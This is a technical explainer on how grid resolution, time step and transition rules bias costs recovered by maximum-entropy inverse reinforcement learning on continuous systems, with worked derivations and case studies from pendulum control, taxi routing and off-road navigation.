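# How grid resolution affects maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on continuous state spaces

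## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the entropy of a continuous quantity

Inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, infers a cost function from observed behaviour, such as recordings of drivers, surgeons or walking animals. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a cost, or from its negative, a reward, and searches for behaviour that keeps the total cost low. One reason to infer a cost instead of copying the behaviour is that a cost carries over to new situations. According to Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, behaviour computed from a recovered cost typically generalises across decision problems far better than a directly copied mapping from states to actions.

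Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) solves the problem with a probabilistic model in which a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method for systems with finitely many states. Many systems have continuous states, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, so using the method in its original form requires dividing the state space into finitely many regions. These regions are the cells of a grid, and the cell width, h, is the grid's resolution. Refining the grid means making h smaller. The recorded behaviour does not determine h, but the method maximises an entropy, and the entropy of a continuous quantity sorted into cells depends on how the cells are chosen.

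### Costs, features and paths

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a horizon (the number of steps) and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes a discount factor that gives later steps less weight; the formulas below set it to 1. In the inverse problem, everything is known except the cost.

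A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. To make the search for a cost manageable, the analyst describes each step by a few numbers, called features. For a delivery robot crossing a room, these might be the seconds elapsed, the metres of carpet covered and the closeness of the nearest person. The cost of a path ζ is then the weighted sum θ·f(ζ), where f(ζ) is the features added up along the path and θ is the weights. Recovering the cost means finding θ.

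Stated this way, the task has too many solutions. Weights of zero, for example, make every path equally good, so they are consistent with any behaviour. One way to narrow the choice is to look for a distribution over paths whose average features equal f̃, the average in the demonstrations. This makes sense because expected cost is linear in the features, so a distribution that matches f̃ has the same expected cost as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions match f̃, so we need another criterion to choose between them.

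### The path distribution and its gradient

Ziebart and colleagues choose by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints. Entropy here is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), summed over all paths. The constraints are that the probabilities sum to one and that Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃. Attaching a multiplier μ to the first and multipliers θ to the second gives the function

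−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) − θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) − μ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 − θ·f(ζ) − μ = 0, and hence

P(ζ) = exp(−θ·f(ζ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−θ·f(ζ)).

The multipliers that enforce feature matching become the cost weights. Z is the normalising constant, which most papers call the partition function. Two paths with equal cost have equal probability, and each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by e. Every path with finite cost has positive probability, so the model can accommodate a demonstrator's mistakes.

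Fitting θ by maximum likelihood leads to the same place. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). Differentiating log Z brings down −f(ζ) from each exponential and averages it over the model's paths, so

∇L(θ) = E[f(ζ)] − f̃,

the model's expected feature counts minus the observed ones. (With rewards in place of costs, as in most of the literature, the sign flips.) If the modelled robot crosses more carpet than the real one did, the gradient is positive and the next step of the fit raises the cost of carpet. The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, so L is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a false peak. This holds for a system in which each action has one certain outcome.

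In MaxEnt IRL, a path's probability depends on which paths Z sums over. Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses between actions at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and it assigns different probabilities for the return trip from B to A. MaxEnt IRL avoids this inconsistency by comparing all paths directly. However, each path in the set counts once, so the probabilities depend on what the analyst has listed as a distinct path.

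### Computing Z without listing the paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, and nobody can enumerate them for a realistic problem. A backward recursion gets round this. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all paths from state s to the goal. At the goal nothing remains to be paid, so Z(goal) = 1. Everywhere else, a path consists of one step followed by a path from wherever that step ends, and so

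Z(s) = Σ exp(−c(s, s′)) Z(s′),

summed over the states s′ within one step of s, with c(s, s′) the cost of the step.

An example graph has a start S, a goal G and two intermediate points, U and V. The steps S→U, U→G, U→V and V→G cost 1 each, and S→V costs 2. Working backwards from G gives Z(V) = e⁻¹ = 0.368. From U the agent can go straight to the goal or through V, so Z(U) = e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ × 0.368 = 0.503. From S it can go to U or V, so Z(S) = e⁻¹ × 0.503 + e⁻² × 0.368 = 0.235. Summing over the three paths, whose costs are 2, 3 and 3, gives the same value, e⁻² + 2e⁻³ = 0.235.

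The same numbers give the probability of each step, which is its share of the sum at the state where it begins. From S the agent goes to U with probability 0.788, and from U straight to the goal with probability 0.731. A forward pass uses these probabilities to calculate how often the model visits each state, which is all that is needed from the model to compute the gradient. In this graph the model's paths pass through V 42% of the time. Suppose the demonstrators passed through V in only 30% of their trips, and the fit has one adjustable penalty for visiting V. The gradient at zero penalty is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, so the penalty rises until it reaches 0.54, where the model's paths also pass through V 30% of the time.

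In a graph with loops, the sum includes paths that go around the loops any number of times, and it stays finite only if the costs are high enough. Ziebart and colleagues cut the sum off at a large fixed number of steps. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their replacement is exact and accepts demonstrations with different numbers of steps. With either algorithm, the recursion has to run again after every change to the weights, and Monfort identifies this repeated solving of the forward problem as the main computational burden in large problems.

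Ziebart and colleagues first applied the method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, using GPS traces from 25 drivers that covered over 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. On trips held back from the fit, the most likely route under the model shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a model that simply took the fastest route. A street map already consists of segments and junctions, which largely determined the states, whereas on an open floor the analyst has to choose all the divisions. Even on the road network, two features of the study depended on how the problem was divided up. To save time and limit loops, the fit compared each demonstrated route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, not with every possible one. The weights also included a penalty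 of 1.4 seconds per segment, which disfavours routes made of many short roads. If the same streets had been split into twice as many segments, the same weight would have doubled the penalty for the same trip.

### Path entropy and causal entropy

So far each action has had one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the 2008 model multiplies a path's exp(−cost) by the probabilities of the transitions along it. Gleave and Toyer use the chain rule to show that the entropy of whole paths is the sum of the entropy of the transitions, which measures how unpredictable the world is, and the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are. A method that rewards total path entropy, as this one does, therefore favours actions merely because their results are uncertain.

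Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced path entropy with causal entropy. At each step they count only the uncertainty of the action given what the agent knows by then, so that the outcome of a gamble cannot influence the decision to take it. In the recursion the change comes down to the order of two operations. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, c(s, a) the cost of the action, and Z(s, a) the value it contributes to the sum at s. The two models use

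path model: log Z(s, a) = −c(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′)

causal model: log Z(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Z(s′).

The path model averages over next states before taking the logarithm, whereas the causal model averages after taking it. If one next state has probability 1, the order doesn't matter and the two equations are identical.

When outcomes are random, the path model and the causal model can give very different probabilities. Gleave and Toyer use the example of a shortcut that succeeds half the time and ends in disaster otherwise. In a similar case, a safe route costs 2, and a gamble costs 0 or 100 with equal chance. The path model weights the safe route at e⁻² = 0.135 and the gamble at about 0.5, nearly all of it from the lucky outcome, so the agent gambles 79% of the time. The model also gives the unlucky outcome almost no probability, even though it follows half of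 all gambles and the agent can't influence it. The causal model uses the gamble's average cost of 50 and gives it a probability of about 10⁻²¹. An analyst who fits the path model to a cautious demonstrator will infer distorted costs that compensate for the model's underestimate of bad outcomes.

The two models agree when a continuous system moves deterministically. Putting the system on a grid can make its transitions random, however, because each cell contains many states that may lead to different cells. The analyst then has to choose between the two entropies.

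### What happens to entropy when the cells shrink

Both kinds of entropy, as defined above, are sums over a finite list of possibilities. A continuous quantity has no such list. Suppose x has probability density p(x), and cut its range into cells of width h. The probability of the cell around xᵢ is roughly p(xᵢ)h, and the entropy of the cell that x falls into is

−Σ p(xᵢ)h log(p(xᵢ)h) ≈ −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx − log h.

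The integral on the right is the differential entropy, which does not depend on the cells. The second term grows without bound as h shrinks.

If x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, its entropy is log 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on a grid of 10 cells and 4.61 nats on a grid of 100. Its differential entropy is 0 whichever grid is used. For the density p(x) = 2x, the differential entropy is −0.19 nats, and the entropies on the two grids are 2.11 and 4.41 nats. Each tenfold refinement adds 2.30 nats whatever the distribution, because identifying a cell takes that much more information.

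Dropping the growing term leaves only the integral, called the differential entropy, which is a poor substitute for the original entropy. It can be negative, as the rising density shows. It also depends on the units. A position uniform over one metre has a differential entropy of 0 nats when measured in metres and 4.61 nats when measured in centimetres. The same dependence on units appears in the recursion when actions are continuous. Ziebart and colleagues then replace the sum over actions with an integral, giving log ∫ exp(g(a)) da, where g(a) is minus the expected cost from action a onwards. Changing the units of a one-dimensional action from metres to centimetres adds 4.61 to this expression at every step. This does no harm if all paths have the same number of steps, because the total added is then the same for every path.

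A nonlinear change of coordinates is more serious because it changes which distribution maximises differential entropy. If we know only that x lies between 0 and 1, maximising the differential entropy of x gives a uniform density. With the same information, maximising the differential entropy of y = x² gives a density uniform in y. In terms of x, this density is p(x) = 2x, which makes values near 1 far more likely than values near 0.

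### Entropy relative to a density

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes, the physicist who proposed the maximum-entropy principle in 1957, describes this dependence on the choice of parameter as a defect that the principle cannot itself correct. The defect does not affect every problem. In one of the paper's examples, an impurity atom sits at one of n evenly spaced sites in a crystal, and experiments have shown that the average of cos(kx), for a known k, is 0.3. The maximum-entropy distribution is proportional to exp(λ cos(kx)). When the sites are close together, the normalizing constant Z is approximately n times a function of λ alone. The factor n then cancels from the equation that determines λ, so λ is 0.63 for a thousand sites or a million. For a single quantity on evenly spaced points, refining the grid therefore increases the entropy without changing the fitted weight.

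Uneven spacing breaks this, and the remedy is to keep track of the spacing. Jaynes's construction from the 1960s, the limiting density of discrete points, does so by starting from points and not from an integral. Place n points on the line so that, as n grows, the fraction of them in any interval approaches the integral of some density m(x) over it. Neighbouring points near x are then about 1/(n m(x)) apart, and a point at xᵢ carries probability p(xᵢ)/(n m(xᵢ)). Putting this into the discrete entropy gives

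log n − ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx.

The log n term still diverges, but it is the same for every p, so it does not affect which p has the largest entropy. The remaining integral is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p with respect to m. It has a finite limit because the cell width scales p and m equally and cancels in their ratio. For the same reason, it does not change with units or coordinates, as long as p and m are converted together. For the density 2x and a uniform m, the relative entropy is 0.189 nats on 10 cells and 0.193 on 100, which matches the limit to three decimals. Maximising entropy becomes minimising relative entropy, and the result depends on an explicit choice of m instead of a hidden choice of coordinates.

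On a grid the analyst makes that choice by placing the cells. Maximum entropy subject to a constraint on average cost gives each cell a probability proportional to exp(−cost), so in the limit of small cells

p(x) = m(x) exp(−c(x))/Z, or c(x) = log m(x) − log p(x) − log Z.

The recovered cost depends equally on log p, which comes from the behaviour, and log m, which comes from the cells. If an animal spends its time evenly along a corridor from 0 to 1, and each cell can have its own cost, ten cells of equal width correctly give a flat cost. If the ten cells instead have equal width in x², the first runs from 0 to 0.316 and the last from 0.949 to 1. The animal is then in the last cell about a sixth as often as in the first, so the fit assigns the last cell a cost 1.82 higher, even though the animal has no aversion to that end of the corridor. A cost with only a few features might be unable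 to take this shape, and the error would then appear as a poor fit or as a shift in the weight of whichever feature most closely resembles log m.

The same is true of distributions over whole paths. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the 2008 path distribution minimises relative entropy with respect to a reference built from the dynamics alone. This reference gives every feasible sequence of actions equal weight, apart from the transition probabilities. They add that, for paths of equal length, this amounts to a baseline policy that chooses uniformly among the available actions. MaxEnt IRL on a grid therefore already has a reference distribution, even if the analyst never chose one, and it is uniform over the grid's moves. One alternative is the passive dynamics, which describe how the system moves when nobody controls it.

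In a path, unlike in the crystal or the corridor, the log h term appears once for every step. It cancels when all paths have the same number of steps, like the n in Jaynes's crystal, but otherwise the difference between routes looks exactly like a penalty. A fitted weight on carpet or on seconds elapsed may therefore reflect both what the demonstrator cared about and the width and shape of the cells the analyst chose. A single fit at one resolution cannot separate the two using the data alone.

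## Turning continuous dynamics into a grid model

To build a grid model of a continuous system, the analyst chooses a cell width, bounds, an action set, a time step, a rule that gives the next state for each state and action, a cost for each transition and a way of mapping the demonstrations to cells. Any of these choices, not just cell width, can change the recovered cost.

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole procedure for a pendulum with a motor at its base. The state is the angle φ and the angular velocity, and the control is the motor's torque, u. With gravity and the pendulum's length both set to 1, the angular acceleration is sin φ + u. The pendulum has five seconds to reach a target state, and the cost is the squared torque summed over that time.

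### Bounds, cells and actions

A finite grid can't cover every velocity, so the analyst first limits the range. Stocking and colleagues let the angle run from 0 to 2π, the velocity from −6 to 6 rad/s and the torque from −2 to 2, which the optimal controls rarely exceeded. The analyst can also take the bounds from the range of values in the demonstrations. But MaxEnt IRL learns from the paths that demonstrators could have taken and didn't. If the bounds are set tightly around the demonstrations, the model leaves out many of those paths, and the fitted reward can't reflect that the demonstrators avoided them.

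The coarsest pendulum grid has 10 cells in each dimension, so each cell spans 0.63 rad and 1.2 rad/s. Radians and radians per second have no common scale, so the grid's designer has to choose the proportions of a cell as well as its size. Smaller cells take more computing time because halving the width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the pendulum and by 16 for a vehicle with two position and two velocity dimensions.

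Sometimes the sensor data limits how small the cells can be. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, mapped passable terrain from satellite images, aerial laser scans and GPS traces of vehicles, without using IRL. They made the cells large enough to hold at least 15 laser points, the minimum for a stable estimate of the ground's slope. Their scans had between 5 and 27 points per square metre, so this rule implies cells at least 1.7 m wide where the points are sparsest and 0.75 m where they are densest. If such grids were used for IRL, the same penalty per step would mean a different penalty per metre in areas with different cell sizes.

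Stocking and colleagues mostly used nine constant torques as actions, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Before accounting for costs, MaxEnt IRL gives every feasible action sequence equal weight, so the spacing of the actions matters as well as their range. Adding torques near zero, for example, would make gentle motion more probable.

### The time step and the transition rule

In the gridworlds common in IRL research, the agent can move to any adjacent cell. This rule is reasonable for a slow robot whose state is just its position, because the robot can stop and turn almost at once. The rule fails when velocity is part of the state. Stocking and colleagues point out that a pendulum swinging quickly towards smaller angles cannot move to the next larger angle, whatever torque the motor applies, yet the rule allows this move.

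The same rule would let a car slow from 20 m/s to rest without changing position, one velocity cell at a time. A real car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from that speed. If drivers brake 50 m before a junction but the model lets cars stop on the spot, the fitted reward has to account for the early braking. It will probably be lower for driving fast near junctions, even if the drivers had no such preference and braked early only because they needed the distance to stop.

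The alternative is to calculate each transition from the dynamics. Stocking and colleagues start at the centre of a cell, hold the torque constant and integrate the equation of motion for a time Δt. The next state is the cell where the pendulum ends up, which may be several cells away. They also record which regions the pendulum crosses, so that the model can't jump over a forbidden region. An analyst recovering a cost function needs a similar precaution, or a long transition could cross a strip of carpet without being penalized.

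Integration requires a model of the demonstrator's dynamics, and the analyst may not have one. Viswanath and colleagues, for example, used GPS traces from unknown vehicles and ruled out methods that recover a reward for a specific agent. With data like this, adjacency might be the only practical rule.

The time step also has to suit the cell width h. A transition that starts at a cell's centre leaves the cell only if the state changes by more than h/2 in some dimension. At the end of each transition, the model rounds the state to the centre of the cell where it landed, which introduces an error of up to h/2 in each dimension. A trajectory of duration T has T/Δt transitions, so these errors can add up to Th/(2Δt), even if the dynamics do not amplify them. Shortening the time step on a fixed grid can therefore reduce accuracy, because the model rounds the state more often, whereas in ordinary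 numerical integration it improves accuracy. A very long time step causes a different problem, because the action can't change until the step ends.

A short time step does not guarantee a correct fit when the motion itself is random, either. *Building general Langevin models from discrete data sets* (2019), which deals with fitting equations of motion that include random forces, reports that the order of accuracy of the time discretisation can change the probabilities of the discrete paths, and therefore whether maximum-likelihood estimates are correct.

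### Distance between adjacent cells

Allowing moves only between adjacent cells distorts distance even for a robot that can stop and turn freely. On a square grid with four neighbours per cell, every move runs along an axis, so a diagonal line becomes a staircase. *Deterministic Path Search Algorithm on Free-Energy Landscape using Random Grids* (2024) gives the staircase's length as |cos α| + |sin α| times that of the line, where α is the line's angle to the axis. At 45° the ratio is 1.41. A robot that crosses a 10 m by 10 m room from corner to corner travels 14.1 m, but its shortest path on the grid is 20 m. Smaller cells don't shorten the grid path, because they add more steps but leave the total length the same.

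Allowing diagonal moves gives each cell eight neighbours and removes most of the error. The worst direction is 22.5° from an axis, where the grid path is 1.08 times as long as the straight line. Averaged over all directions, the grid path is 27% too long with four neighbours and 5.5% too long with eight. Bose, Esteban and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating shortest paths in weighted square and hexagonal meshes*, proved that the worst ratios are still 1.41 for four neighbours and 1.08 for eight when each cell has its own cost per unit length. On a hexagonal grid with 12 neighbours, the worst ratio is 1.04.

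These bounds apply to states at the corners of cells, whereas a MaxEnt IRL grid usually has one state per cell. Bose and colleagues note that the ratio has no upper limit when states are at the cell centres and each connects to four neighbours. A straight path can pass diagonally from one low-weight cell to another through their shared corner, but the grid path has to enter a third cell, whose weight may be arbitrarily high.

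Irregular grids can reduce the dependence on direction. The random grids in *Deterministic Path Search Algorithm on Free-Energy Landscape using Random Grids* overestimate path lengths by about 4%. An overestimate that is the same in every direction does little harm, because adjusting the cost per unit length can compensate for it. *The Squishy Grid Problem* (2025) keeps the square grid but assigns random lengths to its edges. With 44% of the edges at about 0.41 and the rest at about 4.75, long shortest paths came within 0.75% of the straight-line distance in simulations. These results are about shortest paths, but MaxEnt IRL sums over all paths, so accurate shortest distances do not guarantee accurate path probabilities.

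### Costs and demonstrations

If the cost accumulates over time, the cost of a transition is the cost per second multiplied by Δt. Stocking and colleagues evaluate the cost at the centre of the starting cell with the chosen torque. If the cost accumulates over distance, the cost of a transition is the cost per metre multiplied by the length of the move, which is h along an axis and 1.41h along a diagonal. Assigning the same cost to every move on an eight-neighbour grid makes the cost per metre 29% lower along diagonals than along the axes.

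Demonstrations are hard to map to the grid because a recorded trajectory passes through a sequence of cells, but the grid model may have no action that leads from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. Stocking and colleagues conclude that there is no well-defined way to convert a continuous trajectory into a feasible sequence of grid states and actions. They could avoid the conversion because they only needed to know which regions each demonstration entered, which they determined by sampling points along it.

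An analyst recovering cost weights also needs the average features f̃. Computing them from the original trajectories is the most accurate option, but the grid model may be unable to match the result. Suppose demonstrators cover 16 m on average when crossing the 10 m by 10 m room. Every path on a four-neighbour grid covers at least 20 m, so the model's expected distance always exceeds the observed one. The gradient for the weight on distance is then positive at every weight, and the fit raises that weight without limit. The analyst would conclude that the demonstrators cared only about distance, although they walked 13% further than necessary.

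Computing f̃ from the cells makes the demonstrations and the model comparable, but it introduces other errors. Measurement noise can make a person walking along the boundary between two rows of cells appear to switch rows repeatedly. If the recording interval is long compared with the time to cross a cell, the sequence skips cells, and the analyst has to fill in the unobserved moves.

### Two ways to refine the grid

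When making the cells smaller, an analyst can either keep the time step fixed or continue to allow moves only to adjacent cells. For example, a robot that crosses a 10 m room at 1 m/s makes ten transitions with 1 m cells and a 1 s time step. If the cells shrink to 0.1 m and the time step stays at 1 s, the robot still makes ten transitions, each ten cells long. If it can move only to adjacent cells, it makes 100 transitions of 0.1 s each.

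At a fixed time step, the bound on the rounding error, Th/(2Δt), is proportional to h, so the grid model approaches the continuous motion for that time step as h shrinks. But the action set can limit the benefit of a finer grid. Within one second the robot could reach any of about 300 cells of width 0.1 m, but with nine actions it reaches at most nine of them. The other cells only help record its position more precisely.

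With adjacent moves, refinement sharpens the outlines of obstacles and of features such as carpet, but the robot still has only four or eight directions to choose from, so distances remain distorted. The number of transitions is inversely proportional to h, so a fixed cost per step becomes a larger cost per metre and the number of possible paths grows. Computing time also rises faster. Halving the cell width in a plane quadruples the number of cells in either case, but adjacent moves also double the number of steps the recursion has to cover.

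### Unknown position within a cell

Starting every transition from the cell's centre makes the model deterministic, but the real system is rarely at the centre. The analyst can instead treat the position within the cell as random. Suppose a walker advances 0.3 m per step along a corridor divided into 1 m cells. If every transition starts from the centre, the modelled walker never leaves the first cell. If the walker is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell, each step leads to the next cell with probability 0.3, and the average speed is correct. However, this approach adds spread that the real system does not have. After ten steps the real walker has advanced exactly 3 m, whereas the modelled walker has advanced 3 m on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 m.

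This randomness is a problem for the path-entropy model, which multiplies a path's exp(−cost) by its transition probabilities. As with the gamble described earlier, the formula makes lucky outcomes too likely, and here the luck is having started close to the next cell. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still uses a path distribution of this form, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also includes the random dynamics in the trajectory distribution.

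In the corridor, suppose each step has a reward of −1. The weight of crossing a cell in k steps is then 0.3 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹ × e⁻ᵏ. Under the path model, the walker therefore leaves the cell with probability 1 − 0.7/e = 0.74 at each step, instead of 0.3. The average crossing takes 1.35 steps instead of 3.33, as if the walker advanced 0.74 m per step.

If an analyst fits the cost per step to real walkers, who take 3.33 steps per cell, the path model matches them only at zero cost. But the walker in this example has one action and no choice of speed, so the data contain no information about the cost of time. The causal model keeps the crossing probability at 0.3 whatever the cost, so it correctly leaves the cost undetermined. It still treats the crossing as random, whereas a real walker knows how far away the next cell is. Refining the grid at a fixed time step reduces the problem in both models, because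 each step adds a standard deviation of at most h/2.

### Resolution in the pendulum experiments

Stocking and colleagues tested pendulum grids of 100, 400, 900 and 1,600 cells with several time steps. They assumed that the objective was known and inferred only a constraint, a region of the state space that the demonstrators had to avoid. The candidates were the 100 regions of a 10 by 10 division of that space. For each candidate, the method calculates the probability that a path would enter the region if nothing prevented it. The most likely constraint is the region with the highest probability among those that no demonstration enters.

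The researchers simulated the demonstrations. For each of two true constraints, they drew 100 random pairs of start and target states and used an optimiser to search for a low-torque trajectory between the states in each pair, with a time step of 0.01 s. They then removed the pairs that the pendulum could not connect in five seconds, which left 65 demonstrations.

To measure the error in the dynamics, they took a sequence of actions from the grid model, applied it to the true pendulum and measured how far from the target the pendulum ended up. Smaller cells reduced the error, but refining the grid beyond 900 cells helped less. Longer time steps also reduced the error, which is expected if rounding is its main source.

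Constraint inference needed less precision. The researchers compared the model's probability of entering each region with the regions the demonstrations entered. The match improved slightly between 100 and 400 cells and hardly changed after that. With a suitable time step, grids of 100 to 1,600 cells all ranked the true constraint among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. Changing the number of actions made little difference.

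The exception was the 100-cell grid with a time step of 0.2 s, which performed poorly because, according to Stocking and colleagues, most transitions left the model in the same cell. The largest possible acceleration, 3 rad/s², changes the velocity by just under 0.6 rad/s in 0.2 s, and half the height of a cell is 0.6 rad/s. The model therefore never changes its velocity cell, whatever the torque. In the cells centred on ±0.6 rad/s, the angle changes by at most 0.18 rad per step, but leaving the cell takes 0.31 rad, so a pendulum in these cells never moves. With at least 400 cells, performance was stable across the time steps tested.

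The task probably explains much of the tolerance for coarse grids. Ranking 100 large regions depends only on the order of their probabilities, and an error that affects all of them similarly does not change that order. But the same error could change the size of a cost weight. The result is good evidence that a coarse grid can preserve the broad pattern of where a pendulum goes, but it does not show that 400 cells would be enough to recover a cost. Stocking and colleagues also caution that their analysis may not generalise to other dynamics.

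The one larger system tested was a pendulum of variable length that models a person standing up from a chair. Its four-dimensional grid required 2,500 cells, even with only five cells along each velocity dimension. With 15 actions and five demonstrations, the two most likely regions closely matched the true constraint, and the calculation took about five minutes on one processor core.

### Grids for driving and off-road navigation

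With ten cells per dimension, a six-dimensional system would need a million cells. One solution is to replace the full grid with a graph of selected states and the links between them. The road network in the Pittsburgh taxi study was such a graph, but its links took different amounts of time to drive. That is acceptable for predicting routes, but it causes a problem for predicting speed or braking, because the same change in speed per transition can represent different accelerations when transitions vary in duration.

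Shimosaka, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Interval Consistent Graph for Driving Behavior Prediction*, developed graphs for large state spaces that guarantee that every transition takes the same time. They report that their method predicts better and needs less computation than other IRL methods on recordings of real driving. The comparison is between complete methods, so it does not by itself show how much of the improvement comes from the equal intervals.

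Recent applications often use adjacent moves anyway. *CREStE* (2025), a system for outdoor robot navigation, uses the cells of a local overhead map as states and moves to the eight neighbouring cells as actions. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses eight moves and a stop action to predict the paths of road users. Running IRL on a fine grid would be extremely time-consuming, so it first reduces its map from 100 by 100 cells to 25 by 25, which cuts the number of states from 10,000 to 625. It converts the recorded trajectories into sequences of cells and plans for up to 25 moves.

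Pei and colleagues use the same 25-move limit for two datasets, although one requires predictions over three seconds and the other over six, so a move has no fixed duration. The reward depends only on the cell, so diagonal and straight moves through equally good cells count the same. A second network then turns the sampled plans into smooth trajectories with definite timing. *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control* does something similar for a robot arm with seven joints. It fits a MaxEnt model on a graph and then optimises sampled paths in the original continuous space. This approach is sensible for prediction because the second stage can correct errors caused by the grid, but it also makes accurate final trajectories weak evidence that the reward recovered on the grid is correct.

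*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid for the cost but not for the motion. The system learns to drive an off-road vehicle from about four hours of expert driving. Its map covers 100 m by 100 m with 62,500 cells, each 0.4 m wide. The learner's paths come from a planner that simulates a simple steered vehicle, so they do not depend on which cells are adjacent. After planning, the system takes each trajectory state and adds one to the count of the cell it falls in, and optionally to the count of every cell under the vehicle's body. It then divides the counts by their total. The difference between the expert's counts and the learner's shows where the cost should rise and where it should fall.

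In this design, the time step affects the counts. If a trajectory has one state every 0.1 s, the interval between frames in the team's dataset, a vehicle at 2 m/s leaves two states in each 0.4 m cell, while one at 5 m/s can skip cells unless the count includes the vehicle's whole body. Slow stretches therefore influence the cost map more than fast ones. For a related reason, Triest and colleagues cut the demonstrations into 50 m segments instead of segments of equal duration. The experts drove slowly on difficult terrain, so segments of equal duration would have given shorter and simpler paths there. All their experiments used 0.4 m cells, so the results do not show how cell size affects the learned costs.

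## How the grid changes the probability of paths

MaxEnt IRL on a grid gives every path the same weight before it accounts for costs. A region therefore gains probability when it contains more paths, and smaller cells usually create more paths. This happens even if the analyst scales the costs correctly, so that crossing the region costs the same at every resolution.

### A square and a lane

Suppose a robot can leave its starting cell through either of two doors. One door leads to a corner of an open square, 8 m on each side, and the goal is at the opposite corner. The other leads to the same goal along a lane 16 m long and one cell wide. In the square the robot can move only right or up, so every path through it is also 16 m long. If cost is proportional to distance, all the paths have the same cost.

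When each side of the square is n steps long, a path through it consists of n moves right and n moves up, in any order. There are C(2n, n) = (2n)!/(n!)² such paths. The lane has one path at every resolution, so its probability is 1/(C(2n, n) + 1).

| Cell width | Steps per side (n) | Paths through the square | Probability of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 m | 2 | 6 | 1/7 |
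| 2 m | 4 | 70 | 1/71 |
| 1 m | 8 | 12,870 | 1/12,871 |

The floor plan and the cost per metre are the same in every row. For large n the number of paths is close to 4ⁿ/√(πn), so it grows without bound as the cells shrink. With 10 cm cells there are about 10⁴⁷ paths. If real robots used the lane half the time, a fit could reproduce this only by assigning the square a higher cost than the lane.

Refining the grid also changes where in the square the paths go. With 8 m cells, every path follows two walls, whereas with 1 m cells, 38% of the paths pass through the exact centre. Halfway along the path, the robot's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 4 m with 8 m cells, 1 m with 1 m cells and 0.32 m with 10 cm cells. As the cells shrink further, nearly all the probability concentrates near the diagonal, although a route along the walls has the same total reward.

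Replacing path entropy with causal entropy makes no difference here, because moves are deterministic. A model that bases each action's probability on the reward of the best path after it would give each door a probability of one half at every resolution. But Ziebart and colleagues rejected this type of model, partly because the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable under it.

### Refinement that leaves the probabilities unchanged

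Splitting a road segment in two adds no paths and changes no path probabilities if its length, travel time and other features are divided between the halves. Each route over the original segment corresponds to exactly one route over the two halves, with the same total cost, so Z is a sum of the same terms as before.

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used this fact to shrink a road graph. Their full model has about 200 million states, each a road segment. When a state had only one way out, they merged it with the next state and added their features. The merger preserves each path's total reward exactly if the reward is linear in the features. With a neural network as the reward function, the merger is an approximation, because the network's output for the summed features generally differs from the sum of its outputs for the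 separate states.

They also split states with many exits into several states with fewer. This saved memory because every state was stored with room for the largest number of exits any state had. Splitting states too preserves the paths, provided that moving between the parts of a split state doesn't change a path's total reward.

In a test region, merging reduced the number of states by about a third, from 124,402 to 84,069, but barely changed the route probabilities. The average negative log-likelihood, which measures how poorly the model predicts the demonstrated routes, went from 9.371 to 9.381, and the share of routes predicted exactly went from 45.4% to 45.5%. Merging and splitting together made training 2.7 times as fast.

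A fixed penalty per step, such as the one per segment in the taxi study, breaks this equivalence unless the analyst divides the penalty along with the other features.

Grouping the fine paths by the coarse route they follow gives a general test of whether refinement changes the probabilities. For each route ζ, let r(ζ) be the sum of exp(−cost) over its fine paths, divided by exp(−cost) of the coarse route. Refinement multiplies each route's weight by r(ζ), and Z then rescales all the weights by the same factor. The probabilities stay the same if r is equal for all competing routes. Splitting a road gives r = 1 for every route. Going from 8 m to 1 m cells in the first example gives r = 1 for the lane and r = 12,870/2 = 6,435 for the square as a whole.

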